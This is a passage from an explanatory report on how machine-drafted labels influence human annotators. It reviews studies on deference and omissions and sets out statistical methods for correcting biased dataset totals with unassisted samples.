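Beck and colleagues based their hypotheses on four principles that Lyberg and colleagues had drawn up to explain why survey coders accept each other's mistakes. People try to save mental effort. They rely on rules of thumb instead of weighing each case. Liking a source, or feeling similar to it, can override their reasoning. They also expect systems to be logical, so they assume there is a good reason for whatever code they are shown. Beck and colleagues did not test this last principle because they could not observe what participants expected. From the other three, they predicted that extra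 work would discourage corrections, that the first few drafts would influence later judgements, and that attitudes to AI would matter. They also tested whether money would make people more careful.

Three features of the task varied independently, which made eight groups:

| Feature | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| After calling a draft wrong | Enter the right value | Nothing more to do |
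| First three drafts | All right | All wrong |
| Bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% | Offered | Not offered |

#### Which errors got through

Participants caught 82% of drafts with a miscopied digit and about 77% of drafts that gave a real figure from the wrong cell, such as the right kind of emissions for the wrong year. They caught only 31% of drafts that broke one of the definitions, which were shown at the bottom of every screen and required, for example, that a figure cover the whole company. Someone who finds the drafted figure in the expected row and column can easily stop there, without checking whether the row covers every country where the company operates.

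The percentages depend on very few tables. There were four kinds of error but only four wrong drafts among the seven scored tables, so each kind seems to have appeared in about one table. The 31% may therefore reflect one difficult table as much as that kind of error in general.

Participants may also have accepted the wrong draft more from a lack of knowledge than from deference to the AI. The AI's draft for a table from BlackBerry was right, but to see this, participants had to understand the difference between two methods of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of them judged the draft correctly, whereas people who were simply deferring would have accepted it. Better training might have helped them with both tables, and hiding the draft might not have helped with either.

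Beck and colleagues point out that if checkers miss errors that depend on definitions, the resulting data may favor companies that report their emissions in unclear or misleading ways.

#### What extra work did

When participants had to enter the right value after rejecting a draft, they rejected fewer of the wrong drafts, as expected if extra work discourages rejections, but also fewer of the right ones. Accuracy was slightly higher with the extra work, at 68% against 66%. A regression that adjusted for participants' characteristics and time spent found no difference in accuracy, but still found fewer corrections and overcorrections.

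Participants may have accepted drafts they doubted to save effort, which could explain both changes, since some of those drafts would be wrong and others right. The extra step may also have led people to check again. Someone who doubts a figure and looks for the right one may find that the drafted figure was correct.

The result only modestly supports the researchers' advice to have one group judge drafts and another correct them. Judges who don't have to make corrections should catch more wrong drafts, but they would probably also send more right ones for correction. This may still be worthwhile if the correctors can recognize right drafts and restore them.

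#### Skeptics, first impressions and money

At least a week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. The gap was meant to make the survey's connection with the tables less obvious. The more skeptical half accepted fewer wrong drafts, rejected more right ones and were more accurate overall. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those more favorable to AI. Beck and colleagues conclude that attitudes predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did.

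*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) also found that participants who made more errors by following biased AI advice tended to rate the advice as more helpful and to trust AI more in health care. In the study by Goulas and colleagues, the teachers who deferred most to harsh AI scores were younger, highly educated and confident with technology. These are correlations, so they don't show that making people more skeptical would make them better checkers.

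Choosing skeptics as checkers based on this evidence is also risky, because more than half of the scored drafts in the emissions study were wrong. Suppose a skeptic accepts 8 percentage points fewer of the wrong drafts than an enthusiast but rejects 4 points more of the right ones. If four of every seven drafts are wrong, the skeptic's accuracy is about 3 points higher than the enthusiast's. If nine in ten drafts were right, it would be about 3 points lower.

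The first three drafts had no meaningful effect on how people judged the other seven. Perhaps participants judged each draft afresh, as Beck and colleagues suggest. But those who started with three right drafts then saw four wrong ones among the next seven, which could have erased a good impression before it led them to accept many wrong drafts. A month of accurate drafts might make people trust a model far more than three accurate drafts would.

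The bonus had no clear effect either. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have been doing their best, or that £0.75 was too little to matter. It was a weak test of whether money can make people careful, because only the top tenth received the bonus, making it worth an average of 7.5 pence per person on top of £1.95 for the task.

Time spent was not correlated with accuracy in a simple comparison. In a regression, however, people who took longer were more accurate and accepted fewer wrong drafts, though they also rejected more correct ones.

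#### The missing group

The experiment shows which errors people accepted, but not how many more errors they made because they saw a draft, since nobody extracted the figures from scratch. Participants accepted 69% of the drafts that broke a definition. The results are consistent with the draft adding 9 percentage points, if 60% of people working from scratch would have chosen the same wrong figure, or 49 points, if 20% would have. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison with people working from scratch would have been valuable.

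The experiment also cannot show what happens when errors are rare. Four or seven of the ten drafts were wrong, depending on the group, so attentive participants would have come to expect more errors.

### A test with three groups

A better experiment could separate the effect of being asked whether a topic is right from the effect of knowing that a model suggested it. It would randomly assign similar annotators to three groups and give every group the same headlines. The first group would choose a topic from the full list. The second would see a single topic, with no hint of where it came from, and answer whether it is right. The third would see the same topic marked as the model's suggestion and answer the same question.

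If people accept a topic more often when the screen attributes it to the model, the source has influenced them. The gap between choosing a topic and judging an unattributed one is harder to interpret, because it combines the easier question with any pull from seeing the topic displayed. To split the two, the researchers could ask people in the first group, after they have chosen, to tick every other topic that they would also accept. The results for "Minister opens chip factory" might look like this:

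| What annotators do with "Technology" | Share |
|---|---:|
| Choose it from the list | 35% |
| Choose it or tick it as acceptable | 70% |
| Accept it when its origin is unstated | 74% |
| Accept it when it is marked as the model's | 80% |

In this invented example, the share of people who accept the model's draft is 45 percentage points higher than the share who chose the same topic from scratch. The question they were asked accounts for 35 of those points, seeing the topic displayed for 4, and the model's name for 6. A team with these results should spend its time clarifying the guidelines, because hiding the source would remove only 6 points.

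The other causes must not affect the result. "Yes" and "no" should each take one click, with no correction required after a "no", so that rejecting a topic takes no more effort than accepting it. The two groups that judge topics should see the same mixture of right topics, plausible wrong ones and absurd ones, so that both see errors equally often.

A short list of topics is best, because people faced with 20 options may forget to tick some that they would accept, and the researchers would then mistake the oversight for an effect of the displayed topic. The unattributed topic is also an imperfect control, since many annotators will guess that a program supplied it. Another group could see the topic marked as a colleague's choice, as in the grading experiment. To avoid deceiving anyone, the researchers could use only topics that both the model and a previous annotator had proposed.

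A small pilot could detect a large effect of the question but miss a real effect of the model's name. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, about 30 judgements per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 35% and 70%. An equal chance of detecting the difference between 74% and 80% would take about 770 per group, and more if each person judged many headlines.

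### When is a near miss good enough?

A borderline draft can differ from the label an annotator would have chosen without being wrong. Accepting it is legitimate if the guidelines permit both labels, as they did for some of the death certificates that expert coders could code in several acceptable ways. But if the guidelines require a different label, accepting the draft is an error, however plausible it looks. For example, a rule on share prices puts the chipmaker headline in Economy, and a definition requires a company's emissions figure to cover the whole company.

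When an annotator can't decide between two labels, one of them may still be wrong. Most people can't tell two breeds of terrier apart, but a photograph of one breed labeled as the other is still mislabeled. Tsipras and colleagues also found pairs of ImageNet classes that hardly differed, such as "maillot" and "maillot, tank suit". When annotators accept either name for the same swimsuit, the problem is in the list of classes, and it can be fixed by merging the two or explaining how they differ.

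How precise a label must be also depends on what the data is for. A box that covers most of a car may be good enough to train a detector to find cars, but useless for measuring how far the car is from the curb. The team should decide how much imprecision it can accept before anyone sees the drafts. Otherwise, it may set the standard to match whatever the model produces.

It is useful to test whether the annotator would have accepted the other label just as readily. If she accepts Technology when the model drafts it, and would have accepted Economy had the model drafted that instead, she is consistently tolerant. Reviewers should apply the same standard to unassisted labels. If they accept Technology from the model but mark it wrong when a person chooses it from scratch, checking drafts will look more accurate than it is.

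Annotators who consistently accept defensible drafts can still distort a dataset's totals. Suppose 1,000 headlines fit Economy and Technology equally well. Annotators working from scratch might split them evenly. If the model always drafts Technology and annotators accept it 90% of the time, 900 headlines will be labeled Technology and 100 Economy. An audit of single items would find no errors, because every label is defensible. But anyone who used the dataset to compare how often newspapers cover the two subjects would get a result skewed by the model's preference for Technology.

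A project that needs reliable totals should have guidelines that include a rule for breaking ties, even an arbitrary one. Alternatively, the screen could offer a third answer, "acceptable, but not my first choice", and let the annotator name the label she prefers. This takes longer, and some annotators will skip it to save effort, but it lets the team count how many accepted drafts weren't the annotator's first choice.

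## Can a checker find what the draft left out?

A checker can reject a wrong label when she sees it, but if the draft leaves a label out, there is nothing for her to review. This matters when the job is to find things, such as names in a document or cars in a photograph, and the draft has found only some of them, but not when every item gets exactly one topic.

Suppose a document contains 20 names. A model marks 20 stretches of text, but only 16 are names, so it has made 4 false marks and missed 4 names. Precision, the share of marks that are right, is 16/20, or 80%. Recall, the share of real names that have a mark, is also 16/20. An annotator then correctly accepts or rejects every mark.

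| | Draft | After perfect checking |
|---|---:|---:|
| Names marked | 16 | 16 |
| False marks | 4 | 0 |
| Names left unmarked | 4 | 4 |
| Precision | 80% | 100% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |

Rejecting a mark removes it, so the checker can't raise recall this way, and she lowers it if she rejects a real name. Her undercorrection and overcorrection rates are both zero even though a fifth of the names are missing, because those rates cover only what the model proposed. A program trained on this document would also learn to treat the four missing names as ordinary words.

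If the interface lets a checker add marks, she can raise recall, but only by reading the unmarked text as carefully as she would without a draft. Survey researchers have measured how well people find omissions by sending them out with lists of homes to check.

### Homes missing from a list

Before a survey organization can interview people at home, it needs a list of the homes in each sampled area. A field worker, called a lister, can walk the streets and write the list from scratch, or update an existing list by adding missing homes and deleting any that don't exist. Lyberg and colleagues found that listers who updated a list added only 81% of the missing homes.

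An earlier experiment gives a lower figure and also shows how well listers do without a list. Eckman (2010), in *Errors in Housing Unit Listing and Their Effects on Survey Estimates*, used 49 U.S. areas that a lister had already covered for a national survey. A second lister listed each area from scratch. Eckman then removed 556 homes (5.9% of the total) from the first list and added 421 false ones, and a third lister updated the altered list. She chose the places to alter largely at random but kept the false homes plausible. For example, she might add a building at 510 on a street with houses numbered 504, 508 and 512.

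All eleven listers who updated the lists had at least four years of experience. They restored 63.8% of the removed homes and left in 24.9% of the false ones, and each failed to restore at least one home. The next table shows the share of each kind of home that listers included. Its figures differ slightly because it covers the 46 areas where Eckman could match all the lists.

| | Listing from scratch | Updating the altered list |
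|---|---:|---:|
| Homes still on the list | 86.7% | 96.1% |
| Homes removed from the list | 81.7% | 64.7% |
| False homes added to the list | 6.6% | 25.1% |

Listers who had the list found 17 percentage points fewer of the homes removed from it than listers who worked from scratch, even though they were better educated and more experienced as a group. They also included 9 points more of the homes still on the list. Some of that gain may reflect record-keeping, since an address carried over from a list is easier to match than a newly written one, but both groups had to write the addresses of the removed homes themselves.

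Overall, updated lists still included more of the homes, about 94% compared with 86% for lists made from scratch. If both groups' rates stayed the same, starting from scratch would find more homes only if the original list omitted more than a third of them. But homes the original list left out are more likely than others to be missing from the updated list.

The list influenced listers about as much when it contained false homes as when it omitted real ones. It raised the share of false homes they included by 18.5 points. The 6.6% of false homes that listers included when working from scratch may be matching errors or homes that did exist. Listers left more omissions than false homes uncorrected, mainly because homes are easy to overlook even without a list.

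The experiment may also overstate how well the listers find omissions. An earlier lister had found every home that Eckman removed. Homes that a list omits by mistake are more likely to be hidden, such as a basement apartment with no separate door, so updaters would probably find fewer of them.

Listers corrected large omissions less often than small ones. Eckman estimates that they were 27 percentage points more likely to restore a missing house than the apartments in a building that was missing entirely. They restored homes only slightly more often when she had removed every home on one side of a street than when she had removed a whole building. Perhaps they assumed that so many homes would be missing only if they were outside the area. Similarly, annotators given a draft that marks people and places but no companies could conclude that the guidelines don't ask for companies.

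Listers restored removed homes 13 percentage points more often in the areas where Eckman had made the fewest changes. She had expected the opposite, because she thought listers would distrust a list with many errors and search more carefully. She suggests that even the worst lists may not have contained enough errors to make listers suspicious.

Some listers told Eckman that when they couldn't get into a building or tell where an area ended, they had to trust the list. She also quotes a worker who helped update New York's addresses for the 2010 census. Supervisors had told listers to accept the existing entry if they couldn't get into a building after two visits. One colleague did get in and found more than 200 illegally divided rooms where the list had fewer than 10 homes.

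*Confirmation bias in housing unit listing* (Eckman and Kreuter, 2011) found smaller effects in two Michigan cities. Removing a home from the list lowered its chance of being included by about 13 percentage points, and listers kept 17% of the false homes.

Eckman found little evidence that the omissions would have changed the national survey's results much, because households in the overlooked homes gave similar answers to the rest. A model's omissions may do more damage because they are more systematic. If it misses Vietnamese names, for example, anyone who uses the data to count whom newspapers write about will undercount people with those names.

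### Asking whether anything is missing

One remedy is to make finding omissions a separate task. *Crowdsourcing Annotations for Visual Object Detection* (Su, Deng and Li, 2012) describes a way to divide the job of drawing boxes around objects among three workers. The first draws a box around one object, such as a raccoon, and the second judges whether the box fits. The third looks at all the boxes so far and says whether every raccoon has one. If not, the process repeats. Meta's pipeline for SAM 3 includes a similar check on machine-drafted masks.

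The coverage question directs a worker's attention to the rest of the photograph. Somebody else will draw any missing box, so she saves herself no work by ignoring an omission. She could still answer "complete" without looking, so Su and colleagues hid test photographs among the real ones. Some were known to be complete, and the researchers had removed a box or two from others. They accepted 406 of 427 batches of coverage checks. Most of the rejected batches came from workers who had given the same answer for every photograph.

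A coverage check took a median of 7.8 seconds per box, compared with 25.5 seconds for drawing. In a trial with 2,000 photographs of ten kinds of object, Su and colleagues judged that 97.9% ended up with a box around every object. In the rest, the missed objects were very small, blurred or in deep shadow.

Su and colleagues got the 97.9% by inspecting the finished photographs, apparently with the boxes in view, so they may have overlooked some of the objects their workers missed. They also didn't run the process without the coverage question, so it's unclear how many omissions the question caught. The trial doesn't show how well the question would catch a detector's omissions, because people drew all the boxes.

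A coverage question saves less time with text, because a checker has to read the whole document to know that it is complete. A team could make the task easier by asking about one paragraph or one type of name at a time. It could also test checkers by deleting a few correct marks from finished documents and counting how many each checker notices. As with Eckman's removed homes, these omissions may be easier to find than a model's own.

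### Drafts that propose too much

Another remedy is to have the model propose more candidates, as Ganchev and colleagues did with their high-recall tagger. Many models score each candidate and propose those above a threshold, so lowering the threshold adds both real names and false ones.

Figures from a collection of drug labels show a possible downside of the extra recall. *A dataset of 200 structured product labels annotated for adverse drug reactions* (Demner-Fushman, Shooshan and colleagues, 2018) describes how a team at the US National Library of Medicine marked every side effect in the official labels of 200 drugs. The team then ran MetaMap, a program that recognizes medical terms, in several settings to check that the finished data could be used to test software. The table converts the results for two of these settings into counts per 100 real reactions.

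| MetaMap's setting | Reactions found | False proposals | Proposals to check |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Highest precision | 59 | 26 | 85 |
| Highest recall | 72 | 43 | 115 |

Suppose an annotator had used MetaMap's output as a draft. The high-recall setting would have given her 30 more proposals to check and 12 more real reactions. If she accepted one false proposal in ten, about four false proposals would get through instead of two or three. The extra false proposals might also help keep her alert, because errors would be more common. But even with perfect checking, she would have only 72 of the 100 reactions unless she added some herself.

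### Searching before the draft appears

The annotator could also mark every name she can find before the screen shows her the model's marks, then add any she missed. The draft can't discourage her from looking, because she hasn't seen it yet when she searches.

Eckman's experiment didn't test this order of work, but its results suggest how much it could help. Listers working from scratch found 82% of the removed homes, compared with 65% for those who had the list. Suppose a lister who searched first could find 82% of them, and then use the list as well as those who started with it. Only about 6% of homes were missing from the list, so finding another 17% of those would raise the share of all homes found by about one percentage point. The lister would have to do the whole job from scratch and then check the list too. This could be worthwhile if a single omission is serious, for instance when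 a hospital removes patients' names from records before sharing them.

Demner-Fushman and colleagues chose not to use drafts. Their annotation tool could have displayed automatically marked reactions for editing, but they worried that annotators would miss reactions the program had left unmarked and would be slowed down by many false proposals. They based this decision on earlier research and didn't test it on their own documents.

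People also overlook things when they work from scratch, so two annotators marked each section of a label independently. Their agreement, measured by F1, averaged 0.75 on the first 100 drug labels and 0.86 on the rest. Some disagreements were probably about where a phrase begins or ends, but in others one annotator had presumably marked a reaction the other missed. The pairs then settled their differences, and all four annotators discussed any that remained. If both annotators in a pair had relied on the same draft, they would have been more likely to miss the same reactions, and then they would have had no disagreement to settle.

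### Matches that nobody proposed

Sometimes there are too many possible labels for anyone to search from scratch. MS-COCO Caption is a widely used test of whether software can match photographs with captions. Its test set contains 5,000 photographs, each with five captions, and it treats a caption as matching only the photograph it was written for. But many photographs of tennis players fit the caption "A man that is standing up and has a tennis racquet". To find every match, people would have to judge 125 million pairs of photographs and captions.

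In *ECCV Caption*, Chun, Kim and colleagues (2022) used models to narrow the search. For each of 1,333 sampled captions and 1,261 sampled photographs, five models each proposed the five best matches. Crowdworkers then judged 43,200 of the proposed pairs and accepted about half, including partial matches. The original test set had listed only 14% of the photographs they confirmed for a caption, and 21% of the captions they confirmed for a photograph. Even these figures are probably too high, because the workers saw only pairs that at least one model had proposed.

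Chun and colleagues then examined what would have happened if only one model had made the proposals. They kept the crowdworkers' answers about that model's proposals and counted every other pair as a non-match. With each version of the data, they tested how well all five models found photographs for captions. For a caption with eight matches in the data, a model's score is the share of its top eight photographs that are among those matches, with half credit for partial matches. The table shows the average scores, in percent, for two of the single-model versions and the version with all the models' proposals.

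| Model tested | Only VSRN proposes | Only CLIP proposes | All five propose |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PVSE | 39.4 | 31.3 | 42.1 |
| VSRN | 55.9 | 35.9 | 43.2 |
| PCME | 39.9 | 33.8 | 43.1 |
| ViLT | 34.5 | 37.0 | 35.8 |
| CLIP | 31.5 | 39.6 | 32.1 |

Each of the five models ranked first when it alone made the proposals. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, ranked last when any one of the other four made them alone.

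The changes in rank come entirely from omissions, not from annotators deferring to a model, because the crowdworkers' answers were the same in every version. If CLIP finds a suitable photograph that VSRN didn't propose, the photograph counts as a mistake in the VSRN version of the data, although no person rejected it. Better checking wouldn't help, because checkers never see the pairs that the model left out.

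Using several models reduces the problem. Chun and colleagues measure the bias of each version by how far its scores are from those of the five-model version, and they find that the bias shrinks as they add models. The bias has to reach zero at five models, however, because the five-model version is then being compared with itself. They acknowledge that they don't have the true labels.

The five-model version may still favor some models over others. PVSE, VSRN and PCME were all trained only on COCO captions, and their choices are more like one another's than like CLIP's or ViLT's. A good match that only CLIP would rank highly therefore had fewer chances of reaching a crowdworker. This could partly explain why CLIP came last, though CLIP may also be worse at the task.

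The added matches affect which models look best. Chun and colleagues ranked 25 models by how often their top result was a match, first using the original labels and then the new ones. About one in six pairs of models switched order between the two rankings. A sixth model that made unusual but correct choices would still be at a disadvantage on the new labels. A team could ask people to judge its unlisted matches before counting them as errors.

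## How can unassisted items be mixed in, and what can they correct?

Drafts can shift a dataset's labels without anyone noticing, but a team can measure the shift if people label some of the items from scratch. It can split its annotators into groups with and without drafts, ask different people to label a random sample of the items again, or ask each annotator to choose a label before the draft appears. If the team picks the items at random, it can also use the unassisted labels to correct the dataset's totals.

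### Groups with and without drafts

The team randomly assigns each annotator to check drafts or label from scratch throughout. Both groups label the same items, or items drawn at random from the same pool. Comparing the groups shows how drafts change the share of items given each label and the time spent per item. If the team also has a reference standard, it can see how many of the drafts' errors annotators would have made on their own.

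Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021; not the Beck who led the emissions study) ran an experiment of this kind in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*. Twenty-one students from one social science course labeled German tweets as unrelated to the government's Covid-19 measures, or as commenting on them neutrally, supporting them or refuting them. The researchers trained a model on 200 tweets that four experts had labeled, then randomly divided the students into three groups of seven. One group saw no suggestions and another saw the model's. The third group also saw the model's suggestions in the first round, but in the second round the researchers kept retraining the model on each student's own answers.

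Each student labeled about 140 new tweets. The researchers drew all the tweets at random from the same collection, so the experts' labels are a useful comparison.

| Who labeled | Unrelated | Comment | Support | Refute |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Students without suggestions | 40.1% | 34.6% | 13.3% | 12.0% |
| Students with the fixed model | 32.7% | 41.5% | 15.5% | 10.3% |
| Students with the retrained model | 35.2% | 37.4% | 17.3% | 10.1% |
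| Experts | 26.5% | 44.5% | 21.5% | 7.5% |

Students who saw the fixed model's suggestions chose "Unrelated" 7.4 points less often than those who saw none, and "Comment" 6.9 points more often. The model often suggested "Comment" for unrelated tweets. Students corrected this mistake 99 times but probably missed others. If each tweet is treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 7.4-point difference is about 3 to 12 points. But each group's figure comes from only seven students, apparently labeling different tweets, so two or three students with a loose idea of what counts as a measure could account for much of the difference.

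Beck, Lee and colleagues looked for bias differently, by comparing how often students accepted the fixed model's suggestions in each round. The rate was 73% in the first round and 72% in the second, and the researchers conclude that the students remained critical. A steady rate suggests that trust in the model didn't grow, but the suggestions could have swayed students equally from the first tweet to the last. The data and code are public, so someone could run a better test by applying the model to the tweets that the group without suggestions labeled and counting how often those students chose the model's label unprompted.

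The researchers also mixed in 60 test tweets with known answers. Students with the fixed model got 91% of them right, compared with 71% for students without suggestions. But the test tweets came from the 200 that the experts had labeled to train the model, and 97% of its suggestions for them were right. On tweets held out from training, it was right only 68% of the time. The 60 test tweets therefore included perhaps two wrong suggestions, too few to show how students respond to them. A team that mixes in test items should take them from outside the model's training data.

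One student in the third group spent less than a second on each tweet and accepted almost every suggestion. The researchers removed this student's labels. That was sensible for the dataset, but it makes the suggestions look safer than they were. Drafts make it easy to work this way, and people running a project without a strict time check might not notice.

### A random sample with two labels

A team that can't spare half its annotators can keep most of them on drafts and collect unassisted labels for a sample:

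1. Annotators check the drafts for all the items.
2. A program draws a sample at random from the whole set, whatever the drafts or the annotators' answers were. The annotators don't know which items it will draw.
3. People who have not seen the drafts label the sampled items from scratch.
4. The team compares the two labels for each sampled item.

The US National Center for Health Statistics used a similar sample when its staff independently coded 10% of each batch of death certificates.

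For example, suppose annotators have checked draft labels for 10,000 headlines and put 30% of the headlines in Technology. The program draws 500 of these headlines. Annotators who saw the drafts had put 155 of the 500 (31%) in Technology, but people working from scratch put 125 (25%) there. The people working from scratch left out 40 of the 155 headlines and added 10 others.

The checked and unassisted labels differ on 50 of the 500 headlines, or 10%. Two people working from scratch would also disagree about some headlines, so 10% isn't the checkers' error rate. Disagreements of that kind would tend to go in both directions and largely cancel out, so the net difference of 30 headlines, or 6 percentage points, is better evidence that the drafts shifted the checkers' labels. A second unassisted label for each sampled headline would show how much disagreement to expect when nobody sees a draft.

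### A label before the draft appears

The annotator can also supply both labels herself. She labels the item from scratch, presses a button to see the draft, and then keeps or revises her answer. If the program stores both answers, the team can count how often she changed her answer after seeing the draft and, with a reference standard, check whether the changes were improvements.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this arrangement with 19 radiologists at a pet healthcare company. For each of 40 X-rays of dogs, the radiologists decided which of 33 findings were present. An AI tool flagged the findings it rated as likely. Eleven radiologists saw the flags from the start, and the other eight saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis.

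Those eight changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers, or about 5% of the answers that differed from the AI's. In 47 of the 70 cases, they added a finding that the AI had flagged. They ended up reporting 65% of all flagged findings, compared with 71% for radiologists who saw the flags from the start. (With so few radiologists, this gap could be chance.)

The published figures also give a rough estimate of what the eight radiologists would have reported without the AI. The AI flagged about 11% of the possible findings, or some 1,160 across the eight radiologists' answers. After seeing the flags, the radiologists added 47 of these findings, or 4%, so their provisional answers must have included about 61%. Seeing the flags afterwards raised the share of flagged findings they reported by about 4 points, while seeing them from the start may have raised it by 10. A team that counted only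 revisions would underestimate how much drafts influence ordinary checking, because people are reluctant to change an answer they have already given.

Diagnosing first did not clearly improve accuracy. The AI matched the majority view of at least ten other radiologists on 94% of findings, compared with 91% for those who saw the flags at once and 90% for those who diagnosed first. Radiologists who ignored the AI therefore often ignored good advice. On findings where experts usually agree, the radiologists did as follows:

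| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Saw the flags at once | 96% correct | 62% correct |
| Diagnosed first | 94% correct | 66% correct |

We would expect this pattern if early flags help when they are right and harm when they are wrong, but both differences are small enough to be chance. Fogliato and colleagues also describe three earlier experiments with laypeople. One found that people relied less on wrong advice if they decided first, another found a slight gain in accuracy, and the third found no difference.

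Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, but individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a real difference. Radiologists who diagnosed first still felt that the AI had slowed them down, and called it useful for 17% of the X-rays, compared with 36% in the other group. In most annotation projects, asking annotators for their own label first loses the time that drafts are meant to save. A team could lose less time by doing this for only a sample of items.

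### Do habits carry over?

An annotator who has checked hundreds of drafts may have started labeling like the model, for example by putting every story about a chipmaker in Technology. Her labels on items without drafts would then differ from those of someone who had never seen the model's output. This is a drawback of the convenient arrangement in which everyone checks drafts and occasionally gets an item without one.

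In the headline example, people who had never seen a draft put 25% of the sampled headlines in Technology, while the checkers put 31% there. If a third of this 6-point gap persists when the draft is hidden, the checkers' own unassisted labels would put 27% in Technology, and the team would measure a shift of 4 points instead of 6. A larger sample wouldn't fix this, because the same habit would affect every label in it.

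Schulz, Meyer and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains*, tested for carry-over by switching suggestions on and off. University students had written short texts explaining how they diagnosed a fictional patient's disease or the cause of a fictional pupil's behavior. Experts marked the reasoning steps in these texts, such as proposing a hypothesis or weighing a piece of evidence. Five experts worked on the medical texts and four on the teaching texts. Two experts in each field never saw suggestions. The others saw them in some phases and were told to accept only what they would have marked anyway.

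The researchers measured how closely each expert's labels agreed with the model's predictions, whether or not the expert could see them. The table shows how much higher the agreement was among experts who received suggestions than among those who never did, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Phase, in order | Medicine | Teaching |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before any suggestions | −0.02 | +0.03 |
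| Suggestions shown (three phases) | +0.07 to +0.14 | +0.08 to +0.14 |
| Suggestions withdrawn | +0.07 | +0.02 |
| Suggestions from a personal model | +0.13 | +0.08 |
| Suggestions withdrawn again | +0.04 | 0.00 |

The extra agreement faded in teaching once the suggestions were gone, but in medicine some of it remained both times, which Schulz and colleagues describe as a bias that persisted.

The evidence for persistence is weak, though, because it comes from three medical experts with suggestions and two without. The last row also compares the experts' labels with the original model's, but by then the suggestions came from personal models, each trained on one expert's earlier work. Against the personal models' labels, the difference in medicine was −0.04, although a lingering habit should have made it positive.

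Schulz and colleagues call the bias negligible, partly because an expert who saw suggestions and one who didn't agreed about as closely as two experts who both worked without them. But the experts often disagreed even without suggestions, which makes a small, consistent bias hard to detect from their agreement, and such a bias can still distort a dataset's totals.

Annotators also get faster with practice. The medical experts who received suggestions took 35% less time per text than in their own earlier work, but those who never saw any also took 21% less. In teaching, the figures were 20% and 11%. Without the comparison group, the researchers might have credited the suggestions with the whole saving.

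The safest precaution is to get the unassisted labels from people who never see drafts. A small team might instead collect them before it introduces drafts, although its annotators will still be learning the guidelines. If the same people must label both with and without drafts, the team could ask someone who has never seen a draft to label some of the unassisted items, then check whether the annotators' labels are closer to the drafts than this person's are. Carry-over could also have affected the Czech grammar experiment, where the same four people alternated between correcting a parser's output and working from scratch, and would have made the two methods look more alike than they are.

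### Correcting the total

If a random sample has both kinds of label, the team can estimate the rate that unaided annotators would have produced on the whole dataset:

corrected rate = checked rate on all items + average of (unassisted − checked) on the sample

A label counts as 1 if it puts the headline in Technology and 0 if it doesn't. The formula works because the unassisted rate on all items equals the checked rate on all items plus the average difference between the two labels (unassisted minus checked). The team knows the checked rate, since it has checked everything. It doesn't know the average difference over all 10,000 headlines, but a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of it.

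In the example, the checked rate for Technology is 30% in the full set and 31% in the sample. The unassisted rate in the sample is 25%, so the average difference is 25% − 31%, or −6 points, and the corrected rate is 24%. This is slightly lower than the unassisted rate because the sample happened to contain a few too many Technology headlines.

The margin of error depends on how many labels change. The difference is −1 for the 8% of headlines that leave Technology, +1 for the 2% that enter it, and 0 for the rest. Its variance is 0.08 + 0.02 − 0.06², or 0.0964, so the 95% margin is

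1.96 × √(0.0964 / 500) = 2.7 percentage points

If the team used only the 500 unassisted labels, the variance would be 0.25 × 0.75 and the margin would be 3.8 points. The team would need about 970 unassisted labels to reduce the margin to 2.7 points. The checked labels are therefore useful even though they are biased.

The same formula can correct any average, including a model's score. Suppose a model's drafts match 88% of all the checked labels. On the sample, they match 87% of the checked labels and 76% of the unassisted ones. The model's corrected score is 88 + (76 − 87), or 77%. The correction removes the inflation caused by scoring a model against labels its own drafts have influenced.

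### How much weight should the checked labels get?

The formula can also be written with an adjustable weight:

corrected rate = unassisted rate on the sample + weight × (checked rate on all items − checked rate on the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the formula above, and a weight of 0 ignores the checked labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), which applies the method to evaluating language models, notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the cheap labels are biased, so the choice of weight affects only the margin.

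The best weight is the covariance of the two labels divided by the variance of the checked label. For the headlines it is about 0.71, which gives a corrected rate of 24.3% and a margin of 2.5 points. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for the labor saved. If the checked labels cover far more items than the unassisted sample, the number of unassisted labels a team needs falls by a fraction roughly equal to the squared correlation between the two kinds of label. For the headlines this is 0.58, so 500 unassisted labels combined with the checked labels give about the same precision as 1,200 unassisted labels alone.

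The weight matters most when a label is rare. Suppose unassisted annotators would put 2% of headlines in a Space category, while checkers put 4% there. In a sample of 500 headlines labeled both ways, suppose 2.5% leave the category and 0.5% enter it when the unassisted label replaces the checked one. The unassisted labels alone have a margin of error of 1.2 percentage points. With a weight of 1, the correction widens it to 1.5 points, because the labels that change add more noise than the checked labels remove. The best weight, about 0.37, narrows it to just over 1 point.

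A team has to estimate the best weight from its sample, which adds some error. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) cites a result for normally distributed data that the weighted correction beats the sample alone only if the correlation between the two labels exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of sampled items. The threshold is about 0.19 for 30 items and 0.04 for 500. The headline labels' correlation of 0.76 would easily exceed either threshold.

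### Where the method comes from

Survey statisticians call the version with a weight of 1 the difference estimator. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. There, the labels being corrected are a model's predictions, and the method makes no assumption about how good they are. The same argument applies to labels that people have checked, since it doesn't depend on where the labels come from.

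In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) developed a related method for social scientists, called design-based supervised learning. They tested it on collections of about 500 texts, using a language model's labels and 100 randomly chosen reference labels to estimate how common each category was. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, of three estimates for three of the tasks.

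| Task | Model's accuracy | Model's labels alone | Reference labels alone | Both, with the correction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Misinformation | 78% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
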